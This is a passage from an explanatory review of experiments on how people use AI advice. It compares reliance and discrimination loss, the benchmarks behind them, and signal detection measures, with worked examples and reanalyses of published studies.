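Some of the original results fit this interpretation. People who knew the AI's accuracy followed its correct verdicts significantly more often than its wrong ones, while people with the heatmap did not. But the two groups' accuracy differed by only 2.1 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with 1,600 judgements in each group.

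The statement was the same for every review, so it is also unclear how it could have helped people choose between them. Guo and colleagues recommend showing the AI's track record to reduce reliance loss, but here it seems to have reduced discrimination loss instead. The heatmap may have made some wrong verdicts look convincing, but the data don't establish this.

Another of Lai and Tan's results suggests that people did not treat the stated accuracy as a track record. When the researchers falsely said the AI was only 50% accurate, participants still followed it more often than those who saw no accuracy figure. Adding that the AI was right "5 out of 10 times" removed most of this effect.

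### Law-school questions

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, to give people a better chance of beating the AI. The LSAT task had 20 logic questions with four options each. One group worked alone, and four groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence.

Three of these four groups also saw short written arguments. One group saw an argument for the AI's answer, and another saw arguments for its two most likely answers. The third saw one argument when the AI was confident and two when it was not. A member of the research team adapted the arguments for right answers from a test-preparation book and made up plausible arguments for wrong ones.

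All four groups with AI achieved complementary performance. People who saw only the AI's answer and confidence were 20.1% more accurate, in relative terms, than people working alone. Adding arguments did not significantly improve accuracy further. An argument for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that explanations had increased blind trust instead of appropriate reliance.

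Guo and colleagues agreed that the arguments made no significant difference, but disagreed about what limited people's performance. People did better than the AI but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. In all four groups, they followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this excess accounted for only a small proportion of their loss. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

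Warning people to trust the AI less would have recovered few points, even if it had brought them to exactly the right level of reliance. Guo and colleagues therefore want explanations to help people learn when the AI tends to be right.

Discrimination loss also made up most of the loss under the more cautious benchmark, which makes that finding more credible. But the size of the discrimination loss is hard to interpret. The AI was wrong on seven of the 20 questions. A decision-maker with hindsight would know which seven, but a participant would have to work that out from the question, the AI's confidence and any arguments. Some of the measured loss was therefore probably unavoidable.

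The small reliance loss may also partly reflect the constrained benchmark, which puts any extra reliance where it does the least harm. On questions with four options, some of it may do no harm, because the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. If they make mistakes independently and each wrong option is equally likely, they disagree on about 53% of the questions. The AI is right in 41% of these disagreements, the person in 45%, and neither in the remaining 15% or so. Someone who knew the answers could therefore follow the AI in anywhere from 41% to 55% of disagreements without lowering their score. This means people could follow the AI noticeably more often than the ideal decision-maker and still have no reliance loss.

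The AI's answer was also on the screen before people tried each question, so the only guide to their initial judgements is the answers of about 100 other people working alone. Some participants said, however, that they worked out their own answer first and used the AI's as a check.

Guo and colleagues estimated uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recorded decisions. This doesn't show how much the result would change with different questions, and the AI was wrong on only seven questions. The reanalysis gives good reason to doubt that excessive reliance was the main problem on this test, but it is weaker evidence about AI advice in general.

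### Predicting re-arrest

Fogliato and colleagues took their cases from records of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania, 42% of whom were arrested again within three years. Participants first judged 14 offenders without the AI and learned after each one whether they were right. They then judged 25 with the AI's help and no feedback. For each offender, they estimated the probability of re-arrest and gave a yes-or-no prediction. The AI showed only a probability, which the researchers converted into a yes-or-no prediction using a 50% threshold.

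Fogliato and colleagues tested whether people who saw the AI's estimate from the start would stay closer to it, an effect called anchoring. They randomly assigned 260 people to see the estimate together with the offender's profile. The other 271 answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answers.

| | AI's estimate shown from the start | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final yes-or-no predictions | 57.4% | 57.6% |
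| Agreement with the AI's yes or no | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Average distance from the AI's probability | 16.1 points | 13.3 points |

The experiment found no anchoring. The two groups made nearly identical yes-or-no predictions, and people who answered first gave probability estimates that ended up closer to the AI's. Neither group did well. Always predicting "no" would have been right for about 58% of offenders.

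Guo and colleagues drew a different conclusion about the two groups. Both had the same raw accuracy, but this was a slightly worse result for people who saw the AI's estimate from the start, because the AI alone would have scored slightly higher on their cases. People who answered before seeing the estimate had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, for both probabilities and yes-or-no predictions. Guo and colleagues suggest that answering first can bring people closer to the right level of reliance without necessarily helping them choose when to follow the AI.

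The original data give this some support for the probability estimates. The AI was more accurate than most participants, and those who answered before seeing its estimate then moved closer to it. But they usually stopped partway, moving 37% of the distance on average, whereas the reliance measure assumes a choice between the human's answer and the AI's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not suit answers on a continuous scale.

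The evidence is weaker for the yes-or-no predictions. If the AI was equally accurate for both groups, each group overrode wrong advice in about 13% of all decisions and right advice in about 22%. Any difference in their losses would then have to come from the cases each group saw, or from how people's final predictions related to their initial judgements.

Those initial judgements exist for only one group, which is also the only group whose data *Beyond AI advice* later reused. People in this group, who answered before seeing the AI's estimate, changed 10.2% of their yes-or-no predictions, and their agreement with the AI rose from 61.7% to 65.4%. This implies that they switched to the AI's answer in about 7% of cases and away from it in about 3%, which gives a reliance level of roughly 18%. These figures can't be calculated for people who saw the AI's estimate from the start.

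Guo and colleagues show the losses in charts but don't give their sizes or report a significance test for the difference between the two groups. One sentence in their appendix states the opposite result, that reliance loss was lower among people who saw the AI's estimate from the start. This is probably a mistake, since a note on the chart beside it repeats the main finding. Answering first may have improved reliance, but the reanalysis doesn't overturn the original finding that the groups made equally good yes-or-no predictions.

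The reanalysis also compares the two kinds of answer. Guo and colleagues scored both with the same formula, in which the outcome is 1 if the offender was arrested again and 0 if not:

score = 1 − (answer − outcome)²

People scored much higher with probabilities than with yes-or-no predictions. The researchers concluded that people were better at the probability task, but the higher score is not evidence of better judgement, because the scoring formula favours hedging. A yes-or-no prediction scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so people who were right 57.6% of the time averaged 0.576. On the probability task, someone who answered 50% for every offender without reading any profiles would score 0.75.

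Guo and colleagues also compare people with and without the AI on the same kind of answer, which is fairer. The AI improved people's probability estimates but barely changed the accuracy of their yes-or-no predictions. This fits the original finding that people often revised their probabilities but rarely switched between yes and no. Their two answers also often conflicted. When they put the risk of re-arrest below 50%, they still predicted "yes" about a quarter of the time.

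The display may explain part of this difference. Participants saw only a probability, such as 45%, so someone who had predicted "yes" might not have realised that the AI's prediction was "no". Fogliato and colleagues note that people might have changed more of their predictions if they had also seen the AI's yes or no.

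## How is the best attainable performance estimated, and how can the estimate go wrong?

In the 100-image example, we know that the AI is right in 87.5% of disagreements about blurred images only because we made up the numbers. In a real experiment, researchers have to estimate percentages like this from the decisions they recorded, and their method affects how much of a person's loss looks avoidable.

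### From recorded decisions to a benchmark

Guo and colleagues explain their procedure with an imagined experiment. Each of 200 people predicts whether 20 defendants will be arrested again, first alone and then with an AI's advice. This produces 4,000 observations, each containing a defendant's profile, the true outcome, the initial judgement, the AI's recommendation and the final decision.

The rational baseline is the payoff of always following either the human or the AI, whichever does better on average. To estimate it, researchers average the scores of all the initial human judgements, do the same for the AI's recommendations, and take the higher average.

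The rational benchmark is based on counts of how often each combination of signal and outcome occurs. These counts form an *empirical distribution*, which a simulated decision-maker treats as the truth. For each observation, it looks up all the observations with the same signal and follows whichever of the human or the AI scored better on them.

This works well if the same signals recur many times. But a hotel review or a medical scan is usually unique, so when the simulated decision-maker looks for matching cases, it finds only the one it is trying to decide, along with the answer. It then always follows whoever was right. Guo and colleagues call this overfitting and treat the result as an upper bound.

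To get a lower bound, researchers group cases with similar features using k-means clustering. The simulated decision-maker knows only which group a case belongs to. Ignoring the finer details can only lower the best expected payoff, so the result should not exceed the true benchmark. Using more groups preserves more detail, but if the groups become too small, the estimate overfits again. They check for this with cross-validation, learning whom to follow in each group from one part of the data and scoring those choices on another.

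The table shows how the grouping affects the results for the person in the 100-image example, who gets 81 right.

| How the cases are grouped | Rational benchmark | Value of complementation | Constrained benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 80 | 0 | 77 | undefined | undefined |
| Clear and blurred images | 88 | 8 | 86 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
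| Every image separately | 95 | 15 | 92 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

With every image in its own group, the simulated decision-maker gets all 40 disagreements right, following the AI in 25 of them, and misses only the five images on which the person and the AI share a wrong answer. The constrained version must follow the AI in 28 disagreements, as the person did, so it follows the AI on three images where the AI is wrong and scores 92.

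### Mistaking hindsight for skill

Using the upper bound means grading decisions by their outcomes again. It counts all 14 of the person's wrong answers in disagreements as avoidable, although nobody with the available information could have expected to avoid more than 7. The two ratios partly hide this because the value of complementation also rises, from 8 to 15.

Overfitting can even make the estimate show a benefit when none is possible. Suppose the person and the AI are each right in half of their disagreements, and no signal helps anyone tell which is right. The best possible accuracy in those cases is 50%, but the estimate is 100% if each signal appears only once in the data. The estimate averages 75% with two appearances per signal, is still 62% with ten, and falls to 54% with about 100.

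Similar ceilings appear in research on teams of AI models. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) compares the accuracy of four-model teams with the share of questions that at least one member answered correctly. That share was roughly 5–19% above the accuracy of the best individual model. To match it, a team would have to know which model to trust on every question. If four models guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time, but no method of choosing among their guesses could be expected to beat 25%.

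Guo and colleagues measure uncertainty by repeated resampling, called *bootstrapping*. This doesn't correct overfitting, because the simulated decision-maker is given the answers in every new sample. In the example, bootstrapping the 100 images would give a 95% interval of about 90 to 99 for the upper bound, which excludes the true benchmark of 88.

Cross-validation can also miss the problem. Guo and colleagues describe splitting the observations at random, but if many participants judged the same case, their answers may end up in both parts of the data. With the 20 law-school questions, for example, a method with 20 groups could learn from half of the answers whether the AI was right on each question, then apply this to the other half. Keeping all the answers to a question in the same part of the data would prevent this.

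The lower bound has the opposite weakness and can be too low, because k-means groups cases that look alike, and the same recommender may not be likely to be right on all of them. If it grouped the images by colour instead of sharpness, the groups could reflect nothing the person knows about when to trust the AI. With all the images in one group, the estimated benchmark is 80, but the person scores 81. A negative discrimination loss therefore suggests that the groups are too coarse.

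A conclusion is more credible if it holds under both bounds, but other researchers can check this only if they have the data. Collins (2025) reports in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that fewer than 10% of the hundreds of papers Collins had read in the field had open data. This is one practitioner's impression, but Guo and colleagues also had to get the data for their three reanalyses from the original researchers.

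### Missing initial judgements and short experiments

The measures also need an initial judgement for each case. When an experiment didn't record one, Guo and colleagues drew it at random from other people's answers, which can make people seem to rely on the AI more than they do.

Suppose 60% of people working alone answer "yes" to a question, and the AI also answers "yes". The random draw will assign an initial "no" to 40% of participants. If everyone ignores the AI, 60% of those participants will still give "yes" as their final answer. They will appear to have followed the AI in 60% of disagreements, although their true reliance is zero. As long as people keep their initial answer when the AI agrees with it, this error always raises the estimate. It may explain some of the apparent over-reliance on the law-school questions, for which nobody recorded initial judgements.

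Asking people for an initial judgement solves this problem, but the experiments on answering first suggest that it may change how they use the advice. The results may then have little bearing on software that shows its advice from the start.

In short experiments, one kind of loss can be mistaken for the other. Guo and colleagues calculate the constrained benchmark separately for each participant. Suppose eight people share the 40 disagreements in the example, so each sees three blurred images and two clear ones. They ignore the images, and each time they have a 60% chance of following the AI. As a group, they have the appropriate reliance level, so their reliance loss is 0 and their discrimination loss is 1.5.

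But some of them will happen to follow the AI on all five images, and others on only one or two. Each departure from three adds to reliance loss, and one person's excess doesn't cancel another's shortfall. Calculated person by person, reliance loss averages about 0.52 and discrimination loss about 0.98. Chance alone has shifted about a third of the total loss from discrimination to reliance.

### Answers that neither recommender gave

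Overfitting makes the benchmark too high, but limiting the ideal decision-maker to the two recommended answers can make it too low.

With numerical estimates, people can combine their own estimate with the AI's. If a house is worth $250,000, the person estimates $230,000 and the AI estimates $270,000, each is wrong by $20,000 but their average is right. More generally, if two unbiased estimates have independent errors of the same typical size, averaging them halves the expected squared error. A decision-maker who must choose one of the estimates, and can't tell which is closer, doesn't get this reduction.

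Sometimes the best decision is to reject an answer that both recommenders gave. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare disease that neither a doctor nor an AI can diagnose confidently enough to justify treatment, because each has only part of the evidence.

For example, suppose one patient in 100 has the disease, and treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above 50%. The doctor and the AI each have a different finding that is 20 times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. Either finding alone raises the probability to about 17%, so both would advise against treatment. If the findings are independent, together they raise it to 80%, and the patient should be treated. Someone who saw both findings could therefore beat the supposed ceiling, even though the two recommendations alone give no reason to treat.

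### What participants need to know

Even when the benchmark is estimated perfectly, participants who fall short of it may not have reasoned badly, because the ideal decision-maker may know things that they had no way to learn. Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025, the final version of their 2024 paper) that researchers can attribute a loss to bias only if participants had enough information to work out the best answer.

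Participants need to know which outcomes are possible, what they can choose and how their choices will earn points. To form a posterior belief, they also need enough information about how common each outcome is and how the signals relate to it. Researchers should score the answers by the same rule they gave participants.

In a flight-booking task, participants can't tell whether following an AI's prediction is a mistake unless they know how common delays are. Suppose they lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. They know only that the AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and it predicts a delay. If the AI is equally accurate for late and punctual flights, the chance of a delay is 80% when half of all flights are late, so they should not book. When only 10% of flights are late, the chance is about 31%, so they should book.

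Hullman and colleagues examined 46 experiments on AI advice published between 2018 and 2021. Their definition of a decision problem applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, three did so in some conditions, 25 did not, and four were unclear. Only seven of the 39 used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyse their answers.

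When participants have enough information, researchers can check whether losses arise because people start with the wrong prior beliefs, misread the signal, update their beliefs incorrectly, or choose the wrong action given what they believe. When participants lack that information, an apparent error may only mean that they were solving a different problem from the one the researchers had in mind.

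Some researchers leave out details to make an experiment more realistic, because people outside the laboratory rarely know exact probabilities or payoffs. Hullman and colleagues reply that participants fill the gaps with their own guesses, and that nobody knows whether the resulting mix of guesses resembles any real situation. People's goals in an experiment also differ from their goals outside it. A traveller may study a flight carefully because missing a wedding would be awful, and a 50-cent reward doesn't give a participant the same motive.

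A clear problem can still be the wrong one to study. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment on election forecasts in which participants earn money if their candidate wins a simulated election. Voting is free and doesn't affect the result, so neither voting nor abstaining is a mistake. Charging 25 cents to vote would make it best never to vote, but participants could work that out without reading the forecast.

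Another objection is that people, especially experts, bring their own knowledge to a task. Hullman and colleagues suggest recording each person's own prediction and treating the task as a choice between that prediction and the AI's, as Guo and colleagues do. This helps, but people still need some idea of how often each is right. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw the heatmap received no figure for the AI's accuracy. Their measured losses show what they could have gained by knowing more, not that they used their knowledge badly.

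Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can show that an AI made people's answers more accurate, even if participants knew little about the problem. But such an experiment can't show that people without the AI made bad decisions. The requirement matters less when people can check an answer directly, as with the path through a maze.

Jessica Hullman suspects that some of the resistance comes from distrust of anything called "rational". The paper's answer is that anyone who prefers a different standard should justify it just as carefully.

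### What each piece of information could add

In their later framework, which they tested with the house-price experiment, Guo and colleagues no longer limit the ideal decision-maker to two answers. They ask how much a signal could improve on a decision that someone has already made:

complementary information value = best expected payoff using the decision and the signal − best expected payoff using the decision alone

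The ideal decision-maker treats the existing decision as evidence and can give any answer, including a blend or one that nobody suggested. In the 100-image example, this decision-maker scores 70 points using only the person's initial judgements. Adding the AI's recommendations raises the score by ten points to 80, and adding whether each image is clear or blurred raises it by another eight to 88.

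Amin and colleagues define the same quantity for AI advice and call it marginal value. It can differ greatly from the AI's value on its own. An accurate AI has no marginal value if it only repeats what the doctor already knows. In the rare-disease example, the AI's finding is useless alone but valuable to a doctor who has the other finding.

A signal can have a low value because it is irrelevant or because the person has already used it. Some signals are also useful only in combination. If the right answer depends on whether two tossed coins match, seeing one coin doesn't help unless you also see the other. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest averaging a signal's contribution over all combinations of the other signals, an average known as the Shapley value.

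In the house-price experiment, Guo and colleagues estimated how much each AI could reduce the error that remains after making the best use of people's own guesses. The estimate was 4.61 percentage points for the AI with all six facts about each house and 2.00 for the AI with only four. People's average error actually fell by 6.24 points with the first AI and 5.96 with the second, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.555). These reductions could exceed the estimates because they were measured from people's raw guesses.

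Without the new highlights, the AI with less to add helped slightly more. With no explanation, it reduced error by 6.33 points, compared with 5.96 for the other AI. The measure identified which AI had more to add, but people benefited from the difference only when the highlights showed it.

Guo and colleagues also compared potential and actual gains in an existing dataset in which 1,088 people gave their confidence in answers to four kinds of question, before and after seeing an AI's confidence. Both columns are in units of squared error.

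| Task | Value the AI could add | Actual reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

They conclude that the potential value predicts the improvement. The two tasks with the highest potential value showed the largest gains, but of the other two, the one with the higher potential value gained less. Four tasks are also too few to establish a pattern.

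The framework can also show how much information people's decisions leave unused. In another existing experiment, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Their first judgements captured about 15% of the value of all the available information, the AI's predictions about 65%, and their final judgements only about 30%. People who copied the AI would have ended up near 65%, so many must have given its predictions too little weight or used them on the wrong videos. This conflicts with Guo and colleagues' suggestion that people were relying on the AI without processing the information in its predictions. Guo and colleagues also found that people could gain more than the AI by paying attention to flickering faces.

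A third application compared radiologists' reports with five AI models that looked for heart problems in chest X-rays, using blood tests as the ground truth. Every model added at least 20% of the total available value to the reports, and the reports added value to every model. One model was the most informative at every decision threshold tested, so it would be the best choice whatever the relative harms of false alarms and missed disease. However, software had reduced each report to a list of findings marked positive, negative or uncertain, so some of the information that the radiologists seemed to lack may have been in their original text.

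These values are also estimates, and they depend on the statistical method used to predict the outcome from the signals. On the X-ray task, three methods gave estimates of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the value of the information, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues proved that the estimate can be lower than the value the same predictions could support, but by no more than twice the method's calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the event occurs. That limit is between 0.05 and 0.08 for these three methods, so the error could still be almost as large as some of the estimates.

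Information that is valuable in theory may also be hard for people to use. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to pick out details in a text that could improve on an existing recommendation. The study then asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The recommendation came from one demographic group of raters, and the majority vote of all raters counted as the truth.

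| Help shown with the conversation and recommendation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Details chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| Details chosen to add to the recommendation | 60.9% |
| Direct prediction from another AI model | 48.2% |

The direct predictions contained the most useful information in theory, but people who saw them did no better than people with no help. The details chosen to add to the recommendation came from a conversation already on the screen, so an ideal decision-maker would have gained nothing from them, but they raised people's accuracy by about 11 points.

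## How does signal detection theory separate willingness to follow advice from the ability to judge it?

Researchers have to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker would do before they can calculate reliance loss and discrimination loss. Signal detection theory doesn't require this estimate. Researchers measure how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. They use these two rates to calculate one figure for how well people tell right advice from wrong, and another for how readily people accept advice of any kind.

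### Hits and false alarms

A radar operator must decide whether a faint blip is an aircraft. Reporting a real aircraft is a *hit*, and reporting one that isn't there is a *false alarm*. *Beyond AI advice* applies these terms to disagreement cases, where accepting right advice is a hit and accepting wrong advice is a false alarm. On questions with two possible answers, the hit rate equals RAIR, and the false-alarm rate equals 100% minus RSR.

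The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives the person an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right advice tends to give a stronger impression than wrong advice, but the two overlap. The person accepts the advice if the impression is stronger than some threshold, called the *criterion*. In the standard version, the impressions from right and wrong advice follow two normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width. The gap between the centres of the curves is the person's *sensitivity*, written d′, and the position of the criterion is written c:

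d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it.

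Someone who accepts 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice has the same d′, about 1, as someone who accepts 50% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice. According to the theory, they are equally good at judging advice, and the first is just more willing to take it.

When they disagree with the advice, the person in the 100-image example accepts 78% of right advice and 57% of wrong advice. Their d′ is 0.77 − 0.17, or 0.60, and their c is −0.47. The ideal policy accepts 84% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1.84 and a c of −0.08. The person therefore accepts advice more readily than the ideal policy does and is much worse at telling right advice from wrong.

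### The best criterion

The best place for the criterion depends on how often the advice is right and how much each mistake costs. Accepting advice pays if the chance that it is right, multiplied by the cost of rejecting right advice, exceeds the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the cost of accepting wrong advice. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a particular piece of advice is right are the odds for disagreements in general, multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is how much more often right advice gives that impression than wrong advice does. The person should therefore accept the advice when the likelihood ratio is above:

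β* = (chance advice is wrong / chance advice is right) × (cost of accepting wrong advice / cost of rejecting right advice)

With two normal curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a distance x from the midpoint between them is e^(d′x). Setting this equal to β* gives the best criterion:

c* = ln β* / d′

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) applies the same formulas to people watching for danger.

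In the example, the AI is right in 25 of the 40 disagreements and each kind of mistake loses one point, so β* is 15/25, or 0.6. For someone with a d′ of 0.60, the best criterion is about −0.85. At that criterion, they would accept 87% of right advice and 71% of wrong advice, and would follow the AI in 81% of disagreements. If accepting wrong advice lost twice as many points as rejecting right advice, the best criterion would be 0.30, and they would follow the AI in 41% of disagreements.

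The formula also applies to people who can't judge advice at all. As d′ approaches zero, the best criterion moves towards positive or negative infinity, so the person should accept all advice or reject all of it. Lehner and colleagues reached the same conclusion without using signal detection theory.

Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the theory to checking an AI's draft. They count correcting an error as a hit and changing something true as a false alarm. They define over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and point out that a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. The researchers work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of this kind.

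### From alarms to advice

Researchers used signal detection theory to study people and alarms long before they studied AI advice. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, considered cockpits, power plants and automated factories, where an automatic monitor alerts a human operator who then checks the evidence. They modelled the operator and the monitor as a single detection system. Designers usually set an alarm to the threshold at which it would perform best alone, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this is not the best threshold for the pair. The pair's performance also depends on how the operator responds to the alarm, which varies with how much other work they have.

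In this older research, the signal is the danger itself, not whether the advice is right. Danger is more likely when an alarm sounds, so the operator should then need less evidence of their own before acting. Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which the operator and the alarm each have a d′ of 1, and missing a danger is twice as bad as a false alarm. The operator's best criterion is −0.69 without an alarm system, −1.32 when the alarm sounds, and 0.31 when the alarm is silent.

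Meyer and Kuchar also calculated how much a simple yes-or-no alarm can add to an operator with a d′ of 1.

| Alarm's d′ | Highest d′ the pair can reach |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.06 |

An operator and an alarm gain most from working together when they are about equally good. When one is much better, the other adds almost nothing, and trusting the alarm slightly too much or too little can make the pair perform worse than its better member would alone. These results assume that the operator and the alarm have independent information, which Sorkin and Woods did not assume.

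People usually shift their criterion less than they should. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta" and first noticed it in people working without an aid, who adjust too little when the odds or payoffs change. Bartlett and McCarley measured the shift in three experiments with 113 people, who judged whether images contained more orange dots or more blue ones. An aid answered first, and participants knew it was right 93% of the time. After the aid answered "orange", the best criterion was −1.19, but people's average was −0.54. After it answered "blue", the best was 1.19 and the average was 0.60. People shifted about half as far as they should have and were right about 90% of the time, less often than the aid. In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, but this did not improve performance.

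These results may not show that people apply a criterion, though. Bartlett and McCarley found that another model fitted the data equally well. In that model, each person defers to the aid with a fixed probability when the two disagree, however sure the person feels. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the criterion model because its estimates showed the same tendency in nearly everyone, while the other model required deference rates spread evenly from never to always. To decide between the models, they suggest testing whether people override the aid more often when the evidence in front of them is strong. If people do defer at random, c describes their behaviour but doesn't correspond to any threshold they apply.

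Later experiments also found that people used good aids poorly. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), people got nearly all the possible benefit from an aid whose accuracy was close to chance, but far less than the possible benefit from more reliable aids. This fits the idea that people react too little to advice, since someone who mostly ignores a nearly useless aid loses little accuracy. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found that people used an aid very inefficiently when comparing faces.

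### Comparison with reliance and discrimination loss

Sensitivity seems to correspond to discrimination loss, and the criterion seems to correspond to reliance loss. The table shows all four measures for different people in the 100-image example.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the example | 78% | 57% | 0.60 | −0.47 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
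| After a general warning | 67% | 49% | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0 | 1.07 |
| After learning more care with clear images | 74% | 37% | 0.98 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Follows the AI in a random 60% of disagreements | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Ideal policy | 84% | 20% | 1.84 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Sensitivity has one clear advantage here, since the person's d′ rises from 0.60 to 0.98 when they learn to be careful with clear images, while their discrimination loss stays the same.

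The general warning shows a weakness of d′, which falls even though the person is no worse at telling the images apart. It falls because they drop acceptances at random, whereas the theory assumes they would drop the ones they were least sure about.

The two approaches can give opposite recommendations. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 60% of disagreements, so the person, who follows it in 70%, over-relies by Guo and colleagues' definition. According to signal detection theory, someone with a d′ of 0.60 should follow it in 81%, so the same person under-relies. The recommendations differ because Guo and colleagues consider what the person could do if they fully understood the images, while the signal detection formula takes their present ability as fixed, and someone who judges advice poorly should follow a usually correct AI more often.

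That second recommendation depends on the normal curves. They imply that when the person only just rejects the AI's advice, the advice is right about 56% of the time, so accepting a little more of it would help. But the person in the example chooses at random within each type of image, and the AI is right in only 5.5 of the 12 disagreements in which they reject its advice, so accepting more of it at random would lower their score. Even if the curves were accurate, moving to the best criterion would add only about 0.3 right answers.

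The curves are also wrong for the ideal policy. With a d′ of 1.84, the formulas give a best possible score of 88.2, but the highest expected score on these images is 88. The two differ because a smooth curve assumes many levels of evidence, and these images have only two, clear and blurred.

d′ cannot be calculated for someone who accepts all of the right advice or none of it, because z is then infinite. This happens often when each participant sees only a few mistakes. Peh and colleagues use the usual correction of adding 0.5 to each count, but this can give a positive d′ to someone whose responses show no sensitivity. In the example, a person who always follows the AI would get a d′ of 0.21. Peh and colleagues therefore recommend estimating sensitivity across several tasks.

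Like the two rates it comes from, d′ also takes no account of payoffs, which affect only the best criterion.

### What ten datasets show

*Beyond AI advice* applied signal detection theory to ten existing datasets, with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The datasets included the hotel-review and re-arrest experiments, as well as studies of diagnosing skin cancer, identifying growths during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and judging news headlines. Across the datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time.

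People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that people could not tell right advice from wrong well enough and accepted too little advice.

A rough calculation from these averages gives a d′ of 0.43 and a criterion of 0.63, which means that people judged advice poorly and leaned strongly towards rejecting it. When people and the AI disagreed, the AI was right more often than wrong (21% of all cases against 13%), so the best criterion would have been about −1.1. Moving to it would have raised accuracy by about four percentage points, even if people had not become better at judging advice.

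These averages combine tasks with very different results. On the hotel reviews, the AI was far more accurate than people working alone, so people would have improved a great deal just by accepting more advice. On a set of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People's criterion there was already close to neutral, so they could have improved much only by judging the advice better. Explanations from the AI had no consistent effect on either sensitivity or the criterion.

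### Acceptance rates without initial judgements

Only six of the ten datasets contain each person's answers both with and without the AI. For the other four, the researchers estimated acceptance rates by comparison with a control group. They averaged these rates separately for right and wrong advice and treated the averages as the hit and false-alarm rates.

The method can show acceptance where there is none, because it counts apparent movements away from the advice as zero, so they don't cancel out chance movements towards it. In the hotel-review data, only five people in each group judged each review. If opinion were evenly split and the advice had no effect, the method would still give an average acceptance rate of about 19%. The error affects right and wrong advice alike, so it can make people seem worse at telling the two apart.

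The other datasets have this problem too. In the colonoscopy study, doctors judged the same videos at least two weeks apart, first without the AI's diagnosis and then with it. If a doctor changed their mind for some other reason and happened to match the AI, the method counts the change as accepting the AI's advice.

The 80% rejection rate also includes some cases with no real advice to reject. In the headline study, the researchers counted ChatGPT's answer as wrong when it said it was unsure. By their figures, this accounted for 13 of its 19 wrong answers on the 40 headlines.

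### Asking a second person

The researchers compared AI advice with another procedure, in which the person and the AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen either answer, breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain ranged from 0.2 points on beer reviews to 6.6 on hotel reviews.

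To explain the difference, the researchers wrote a formula for each procedure. If h is a person's accuracy alone, a is the AI's accuracy, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate, then:

accuracy with advice = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)aH

accuracy with a tie-breaker = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

In both formulas, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second covers cases where only the person is right, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right. How well advice works depends on how well people respond to it, while the tie-breaker only has to be good at the task.

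The formulas correctly predicted which procedure would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. This is weaker evidence for the formulas than a test on new data would be, because the hit and false-alarm rates came from the same data as the results. The formulas also assume that people and the AI make mistakes independently. If they did, a tie-breaker would be right equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, but tie-breakers chose the right answer 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong. People and the AI evidently find many of the same cases hard.

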